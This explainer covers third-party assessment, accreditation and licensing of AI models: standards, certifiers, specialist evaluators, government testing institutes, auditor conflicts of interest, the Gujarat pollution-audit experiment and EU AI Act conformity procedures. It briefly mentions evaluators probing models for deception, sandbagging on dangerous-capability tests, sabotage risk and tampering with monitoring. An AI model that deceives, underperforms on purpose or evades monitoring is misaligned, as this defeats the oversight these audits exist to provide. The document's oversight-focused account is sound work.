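# Third-party assessment and licensing of AI models: who does the testing, what it costs, and how the cost falls on small and open-source developers

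## What assessment, accreditation and licensing mean

In a third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), someone who is neither the developer nor the customer checks an AI model, a product that contains one, or the company behind it. The assessor may run laboratory tests, read the company's records or visit its offices. Licensing goes further by requiring a government's approval before a developer may release a model or, in stricter versions, build it. Outside checks predate AI, and *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists machinery and diagnostic medical devices among the products for which European Union (EU) law already has formal assessments.

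People disagree about how much assessment, accreditation and licensing AI needs. A developer knows its own model best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and an outsider may catch what the developer missed or chose to hide. The main objection is the cost. A large company can spread the bill for an assessment over millions of customers, while a firm of five people, or a group of volunteers who give their model away, may stay out of the market. *Informing Possible Futures* (2023), a background paper for an AI workshop, lists "time and money barriers to entry" among four concerns from the literature on audits. Another is that auditors will compete by lowering their standards. *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, argues for giving third parties a real role but concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone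 accountable.

### Who does the checking

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly for use in any industry. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, system, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Those requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or another specification, and the demonstration can fail.

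In a first-party assessment, the provider of a product checks it, or an outside consultant does so on the provider's behalf and under its control. A developer that hires a security firm to attack its model, writes the firm's instructions and directs the work has therefore carried out a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

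An assessor paid by the developer can still be a third party under that last definition, because independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. An independent assessor may not be impartial, for example if it hopes the developer will hire it again next year.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

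A test determines some characteristic of a thing by following a procedure. For example, a laboratory tests a model when it gives the model several hundred questions about growing dangerous viruses and scores the answers. People in AI usually call this a model evaluation. The result is a measurement, which becomes a pass or a fail only if somebody has decided what score is acceptable.

An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. The auditor of an AI company might read its incident logs, interview staff and check whether the company ran the safety tests it had promised, without querying the model. In AI, the term is used much more loosely. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a conference talk, had already heard two or three meanings of "audit" that day, including the verification of corporate practices and the use of computer chips to confirm facts about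 a model. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) concludes that without settled practices and standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has passed an audit, whoever carried it out.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met. When the developer makes the same statement about its own product, the correct word is declaration. A certificate can cover a product, or it can cover a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its affairs. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements of the second kind for organisations that build or use AI. Dubai's immigration directorate holds such a certificate, according to Ali, in *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification*. The certifier was BSI, the British standards institution, and the Dutch Accreditation Council stood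 behind it. The certificate concerns how the directorate manages AI. It contains no score for any model the directorate uses. (The same article goes on to call the certificate an "accreditation", a common slip.)

Each activity has its own rulebook for the people who carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, matches activities to rulebooks as follows.

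| Activity | What the assessor does | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examines an object and judges it against requirements | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Verification and validation | Confirms that a claim is true, or plausible for an intended use | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Management-system certification | Audits how an organisation runs its affairs and certifies the result | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
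| Product, process or service certification | Certifies that the product, process or service meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Accreditation | Examines the assessors themselves | ISO/IEC 17011 |

CEN-CENELEC prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, for outside assessment of the AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, not whether a particular product meets the requirements.

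### From the standard to the regulator

Suppose a small company, Fernlight, sells software that marks suspected fractures on X-ray images, in a country where the law requires an outside assessment before hospitals may use such software. Parliament has set only a general requirement, that the software be accurate enough for its purpose. A standards body turns that into criteria someone can check: which kinds of image the test must include, how many fractures the software may miss, and what records the company must keep.

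Fernlight builds to the standard, runs the tests and writes up the results, which is first-party assessment. A hospital considering buying the software tries it on last year's scans, which is second-party assessment. Then, for third-party assessment, Fernlight applies to a certification body, whose staff read the file, repeat some tests or send them to a laboratory, and issue or refuse a certificate.

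People have reason to trust the certification body because an accreditation body, usually a national one, has examined it and confirmed that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular line of work. The accreditor has never seen Fernlight's X-ray software. CEN-CENELEC describe accreditation as the last level of public control in the system, and accreditors in different countries recognise one another's work through international agreements. The regulator decides which certificates count under the law, monitors products on sale and steps in when one goes wrong. It, too, may not have examined Fernlight's software before then.

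After issuing a certificate, the certifier can repeat its checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. ISO/IEC also warn that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own. A certificate for software can become outdated when the software changes. If Fernlight retrains its product in the spring, the certificate may still describe the previous autumn's version.

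Real chains vary in who does what. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, publishes the requirements for certification bodies and approves the criteria they apply, according to its *Certification schemes*. The national accreditation body, UKAS, then accredits those bodies and keeps a public register of them. The ICO thus does part of the work that Fernlight's country left to a standards committee.

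In accreditation, an official body approves an assessor, which then evaluates the product. Under model licensing, the government decides whether a particular model may be released. Some American bills use "license" in a different sense, for a state agency's approval of private assessors known as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing these assessors does not by itself make a model's release depend on government permission. A copyright licence is separate from both kinds of approval and sets out what users may do with a piece of software.

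### Models, systems and openness

Fernlight probably built its software on an existing AI model, perhaps a general-purpose one, able to perform many different tasks, that a much larger company had trained. The model is the trained core of the software, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A system is the model plus everything that makes it usable for a purpose: in this case, the interface, the connection to the hospital's image archive, and the rule that sends doubtful scans to a radiologist.

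The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats models and systems as separate legal objects. The "provider" of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even if it is free. In the X-ray case, the large company is the provider of the model and Fernlight is the provider of the system. The large company must document its model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Serban and colleagues stress that the Act's conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, so the general-purpose model underneath does not go through it separately. Whether a law names the model or the system can therefore determine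 which company must arrange and pay for the check.

Openness also comes in degrees. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and run it. It is open source if people also have the permissions and materials they need to use, study, modify and share it. If a company publishes a model's weights but forbids certain uses and doesn't disclose its training data, the model is open-weight but not open source. Outside researchers can test such a model without asking permission, but they cannot examine how the developer chose the data. The label also has legal consequences, because the AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other provisions, such as those on prohibited practices.

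### How often the rules call for an outsider

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) gives some idea of how common outside assessment is in written AI rules. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Kenya to Japan, chosen because they matter to AI policy but host no developer at the very front of the field. This excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read through statutes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills. They divided the relevant texts into provisions, roughly one per section of a document, using AI tools for part of the extraction. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

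They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. A provision counted only if it directed a particular actor to measure or check something and identified what. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and appear in both groups, so the two figures overlap, and not all thirty make an outside check compulsory. Thirty provisions give the job to a national authority, and twenty-three set up institutes, toolkits or test programmes without requiring anyone to carry out an evaluation.

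Only six of these 136 provisions are in binding law. Four of the six require somebody to do an evaluation, and two apply to the company that built the model: one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU provision.) Even the EU, which requires the most powerful models to be evaluated, does not require an outside evaluator. Most provisions also name a kind of test without setting a failing score.

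These figures support the claim that rule-writers in the sample usually let organisations check themselves. They don't show how often outside assessments take place, because the researchers coded the texts of documents, not what organisations did. Counting by section also gives long documents more weight. The researchers warn against generalising from the sample, which they chose for variety. A document's legal form can also mislead. A Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey".

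Where third parties do appear, they tend to arrive at the point of certification, after development, and through older kinds of regulation. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, on a pattern familiar from finance. The most explicit scheme in the sample belongs to the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own laws, and it grew out of data protection. Regulation 10, which Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) dates to late 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* forbid anyone to use such a system commercially for certain high-risk processing unless four conditions hold:

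- the Commissioner of Data Protection has set audit and certification requirements for such systems;
- the system meets all of them;
- it processes data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved;
- the organisation using or operating it has appointed an officer responsible for autonomous systems.

An official note adds that until the requirements exist, no system may do this kind of processing at all.

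The framework that fills the gap relies on the Commissioner's existing power to accredit certification bodies, which certify systems. Schwab and colleagues date it to 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *Dubai AI Seal* dates its publication by the DIFC to 2024; the later date may be that of a revision. In a consultation that closed on 18 July 2026, the DIFC proposed a Regulation 11 that would let the Commissioner recognise accreditation and certification frameworks from elsewhere. Hadef & Partners expects in *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) that this could spare firms with a recognised certificate from starting certification again in Dubai.

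The DIFC's guidance calls the arrangement a "permissive certification-based regime" and contrasts it with one in which firms must obtain licences or registrations from the Commissioner. The two regimes differ little for a firm without a certificate, which may not put its system to high-risk commercial use under either. The larger difference is who decides. In Dubai, an accredited certifier decides by applying the Commissioner's requirements, while under a licensing law the government itself would decide.

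## Who tests AI models, and who pays them

Certifiers like those in Dubai's scheme check organisations and products, but they do not usually test models for dangerous abilities. Small specialist groups and a few government institutes do most of that testing, while accounting firms examine companies' controls and public statements. A developer's choice of assessor therefore determines what the check covers.

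### Certifiers and accountants

BSI, which certified Dubai's immigration directorate, is both Britain's national standards body and a commercial certifier. Germany's TÜV companies, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, grew out of associations that nineteenth-century factory owners founded to prevent steam boiler explosions. These firms certify management systems in many industries and assess products such as medical devices. In AI, they can audit an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 or examine a particular product's technical file and test results. The client opens its records, makes staff available for interview and pays the fee. Certifiers are usually accredited, but only for specific standards and product types. To assess high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, a certifier also needs a member state to designate it as a notified body.

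Accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC model their work on the financial audit, in which an outsider reads confidential records and gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. Their most established product for software companies is probably the SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that some leading AI developers already commission these reports. A SOC 2 examiner can check whether former employees lose their access on time, but doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Accountants sign the reports under a professional licence and don't need ISO accreditation to do so.

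### Specialist evaluators

A newer group of organisations tests the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. METR, a non-profit in California, studies how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own and what harm could follow. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines models' inner workings. FAR.AI and Gray Swan, among others, try to break the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

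These organisations are small. In January 2026 METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field, including government institutes, has a few hundred full-time employees. Most of the private groups are funded by philanthropy and payments from AI developers. The field had no accreditation programme of its own, and Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded an AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

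How much an evaluator can find depends on the access the developer gives it. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the weights and internal calculations. Evaluators may also want material beyond the finished model, such as training data, logs, or a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

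When Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, most evaluators had only black-box access to models. METR and Apollo had been given more access in trials, but as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, it was limited to remote testing, some internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions of models, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on certain points.

### Government institutes

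The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, much more than its American counterpart. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't need fees from developers, but they depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

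The American institute began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it evaluate models before release and renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Private companies can also write the tests. In October Scale AI, a data company, published DualChem, a benchmark of chemical risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

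Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest but leaves a political one. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the ABC News version, adds that the "tiny" division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An administration could pressure such an office to help a favoured company or harm another. A statute would make the centre more secure, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

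### What accreditation establishes

To accredit an assessor, an accreditation body reads the assessor's procedures, visits its offices and watches its staff do real work. It then grants accreditation for a stated scope and rechecks the assessor periodically. The scope matters because a laboratory accredited to measure lead in paint has not shown that it can test brakes.

Four standards matter most for AI:

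- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** applies to bodies that certify management systems. They must define the competence each audit needs, carry out the first audit in two stages, return at least once a year and repeat the full exercise every three years. The people who decide on the certificate cannot be the ones who did the audit, and the body may not sell consultancy on management systems.
- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in 2025, adds requirements to 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors need knowledge of AI and its risks, and the standard gives rules for working out how long an audit should take.
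- **ISO/IEC 17065** applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. It, too, separates evaluation from decision. If the certifier relies on laboratory tests, the laboratory must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. The certifier may not make access to certification depend on the size of the client, although nothing obliges it to charge a small client less.
- **ISO/IEC 17025** applies to testing laboratories. A laboratory must use suitable methods, validate those that are new or non-standard, evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements, and check its results, where possible by comparing them with other laboratories'.

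An assessor can meet the first two in full without ever testing a model. Suppose a developer's rules require a test before every release of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons. A management-system auditor checks that the rule exists, that a qualified person is responsible for it, and that the latest releases each have a signed test report. All of that can be in order even if the test was poor, perhaps because nobody on the team knew enough virology to see that an answer was nearly right, or because the testers gave up after the model's first refusal.

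Testers looking for a dangerous capability have to draw out the model's best performance, with help from specialists in the field, and check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Even then, finding nothing doesn't prove that the capability is absent.

ISO/IEC 17025 looks like the natural standard for this work, but its requirements are hard to meet. An accreditor can examine how well a laboratory follows a validated method, but the field hasn't yet agreed on one for many dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators use different threat models, scoring rules and procedures, and that small differences in set-up can produce substantially different results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

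### When the developer chooses and pays

Accreditation also does little to change the fact that the developer usually picks its assessor, pays it, and settles by contract what the assessor may see and publish. An assessor that reports bad results may not get the next contract, and other developers will hear about it. Even without bribery, assessors have a reason to be lenient if lenient ones get more customers than strict ones.

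The standard warning from finance is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit put both fees at risk. Andersen's auditors were also partly checking arrangements that their own firm had helped to design.

In AI, access can matter as much as money. A non-profit that charges a developer nothing still needs early access to the next model, and the developer can withhold it. As late as September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) described safety claims about AI as resting entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies had selected. (Pre-release testing by governments makes "entirely" too strong.)

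Reputation, however, gives evaluators a reason to be strict, because an assessment from a firm widely known to be lenient is worth little. Leniency may hurt a firm more reliably in a market with a few prominent evaluators than in one with hundreds of obscure ones. Nobody has measured how strong this restraint is in AI.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution control offers better evidence, because economists have tried changing who picks and pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and measured the pollution from their pipes and chimneys.

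The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any that cheated. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit.

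The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
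4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's figures matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of cases, and suspiciously many of their readings were just below the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest auditors.

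The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the economists belong, gives the fall as 28% and mentions both air and water, but the paper found a clear drop only in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it. The estimated fall in average pollution also depends on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves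 it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. They note that reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They tentatively estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

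The economists caution that their results may not hold in other sectors, such as AI, although they believe every third-party audit market has the same underlying conflict. The experiment shows that false reporting can be widespread even when auditors are certified and threatened with being struck off. This is a reason to doubt that accreditation alone will keep AI assessors honest.

The remedy is harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could catch a false reading within days. Most written rules on AI evaluation set no failing score, and a developer may have changed the model before a second team can check it. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Between 34 and 42 firms took part in Gujarat each year, but only a handful of evaluators in the world may be qualified to test for biological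 risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when it needs a long time to get to know its client, which is probably true of frontier developers.

Truthful audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator acted on them, and an accurate report on a model may change little if no law attaches a consequence to it. Gujarat also had unusually broad agreement, including among industry and the auditors themselves, that the old system had failed. 3ie, an evaluation funder that helped pay for the research, credits the reform partly to that consensus and to a history of court supervision. Payment from a central fund and unannounced re-checks of a sample of results seem the easiest parts to borrow. Neither needs a large pool of auditors, though the re-checker must be independent of the original auditor.

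### Levels of assurance and independent payment

The most complete proposal for outside audits of frontier developers is the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. It covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art, and mostly leaves open-weight models aside. The paper has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the market they describe.

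The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. An accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the risk, because the company may run a less restricted version internally, change a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well while leaving the weights easy to steal.

Since no audit can check everything, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how far to trust the result.

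| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some chains of thought, selected documents | Hidden systems, deliberate concealment, gaps between paperwork and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews, samples of logs | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
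| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and the paper acknowledges that some professions wouldn't call this an audit. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its dates for the two higher levels assume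 heavy investment. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

The independence rules come largely from finance. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and others on the team must disclose theirs. Audit firms must keep auditing separate from consulting, observe a waiting period when staff move to or from a developer, and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share of fees at 10% or 15%. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. An oversight body, modelled on the one that has inspected American financial auditors since the Enron scandal, would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

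Fees may not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider that insufficient, since an auditor still wants to be hired again. At AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. They list several possible sources:

- insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk;
- a fund run by a regulator;
- businesses that use the models in high-stakes work;
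- a levy on the whole industry.

They find little evidence on how well any of these works, so they don't choose among them, but they want progress by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address the same problem.

### Access, secrecy and scarce expertise

Developers have security reasons to limit auditors' access to their models. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, as advisers do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material private, but only on small models that no customer was using.

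Evaluators also have little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days. They face tight limits on how many questions they may send, faults that appear hours into a test, and developers that update the model halfway through or substitute a weaker version when their computers are busy. Verma and colleagues note that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, which leaves auditors with little to check.

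Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge an assessor's work. Most evaluations take place under confidential contracts, and some developers mention outside testers without naming them. Government testing can be just as secretive. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new US process for advanced AI remained confidential. Some secrecy is justified, because a published test for bioweapons knowledge could be dangerous and developers could train on the questions. A partial solution is to let an outsider read the full document and tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done with one developer's safety document.

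The shortage of experts will take longer to fix, and the independence rules make it worse. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them and still hold shares, which former employees of a private company often cannot sell quickly. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting such people do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no direct stake. It also suggests training university researchers and protecting auditors from lawsuits, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels. There would not be enough people if all of those developers asked for the highest level at once.

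## How a European conformity assessment proceeds

The EU's AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk AI systems, but in most uses outside regulated products the provider does the assessment itself. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applications would assess its own system. But a firm that sells casinos a camera system to recognise gamblers who have asked to be turned away at the door may well have to pay a notified body to do the assessment.

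### When the rules apply

Neither firm has to do anything yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were both late, and in July the EU postponed the rules. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The main dates are now these:

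| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and on general-purpose models began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules began to apply, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for sensitive uses such as recruitment and biometrics (Annex III) |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
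| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The delay doesn't extend to general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

A high-risk system already on sale when its rules take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If the camera firm lawfully sells a single unit in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment. This spares firms from reworking finished products, but it also gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and put off improvements.

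### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider classifies its own system, which can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment for that kind of product. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification.

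A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common format. The provider must write down its reasons and still register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception, so the recruitment firm can't use it for software that ranks applicants.

The casino cameras fall under remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the definition: identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport they have just presented only verifies an identity, and Annex III leaves that out. (Whether data protection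 law allows the casino to use the cameras is a separate matter.)

The 2026 amendment narrowed the high-risk class for AI in products. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act's main procedure. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

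### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. (Anyone looking it up on the European Commission's *Article 43* page should know that the page shows the third paragraph, on products, in its old form.)

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider, by "internal control" under Annex VI |
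| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider under Annex VI or a notified body under Annex VII, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body under Annex VII |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires |

If the buyer of a biometric system is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

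The camera firm's options therefore depend on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard was ready and the rest were still in development.

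That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took legal effect on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which concerns how the provider runs its business. EN 18286 probably doesn't let the camera firm assess itself, because the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. If those standards aren't ready in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued common specifications in their place, the camera firm will need a notified body.

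For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing assessment. If Fernlight sold its X-ray software in the EU, the notified body that examined it as a medical device would also check it against the AI Act. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The manufacturer may still do so after adding AI, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

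### How the recruitment firm checks itself

The Act sets seven groups of requirements for a high-risk system. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting.

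Under Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, the recruitment firm checks three things:

1. Its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the software meets the requirements.
3. The way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match that documentation.

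Much of the work would concern data. If the firm trained its software on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions, the software may have learned to prefer the same kinds of people the employer did. The firm would have to look for this, correct it, and record how well the software works for different groups of applicants. It would also have to make sure that recruiters can understand and override the software's rankings.

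Nobody outside the firm has to see the file before the software goes on sale. The firm must keep it for ten years, and a market surveillance authority can ask for it. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms (small mid-caps). It also let small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality management systems, which only microenterprises could do before.

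### What a notified body examines

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the camera firm first applies to a notified body of its choice. The firm submits its technical documentation and quality procedures, and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another body.

The notified body first assesses the firm's quality management system, checking that it has working procedures for controlling changes, testing new versions and dealing with complaints. It gives reasons for its decision, then reads the technical documentation for the camera system. Where relevant, and only as far as the assessment requires, the firm must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary.

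If the documents aren't enough, the notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests. It must carry out adequate tests itself if the firm's own tests don't satisfy it. For casino cameras, it might want to know how often the system confuses two people with similar faces, and whether that happens more in poor light or to people with darker skin. A false match can humiliate an ordinary customer, and a missed match can let in a gambler who had asked for help staying away.

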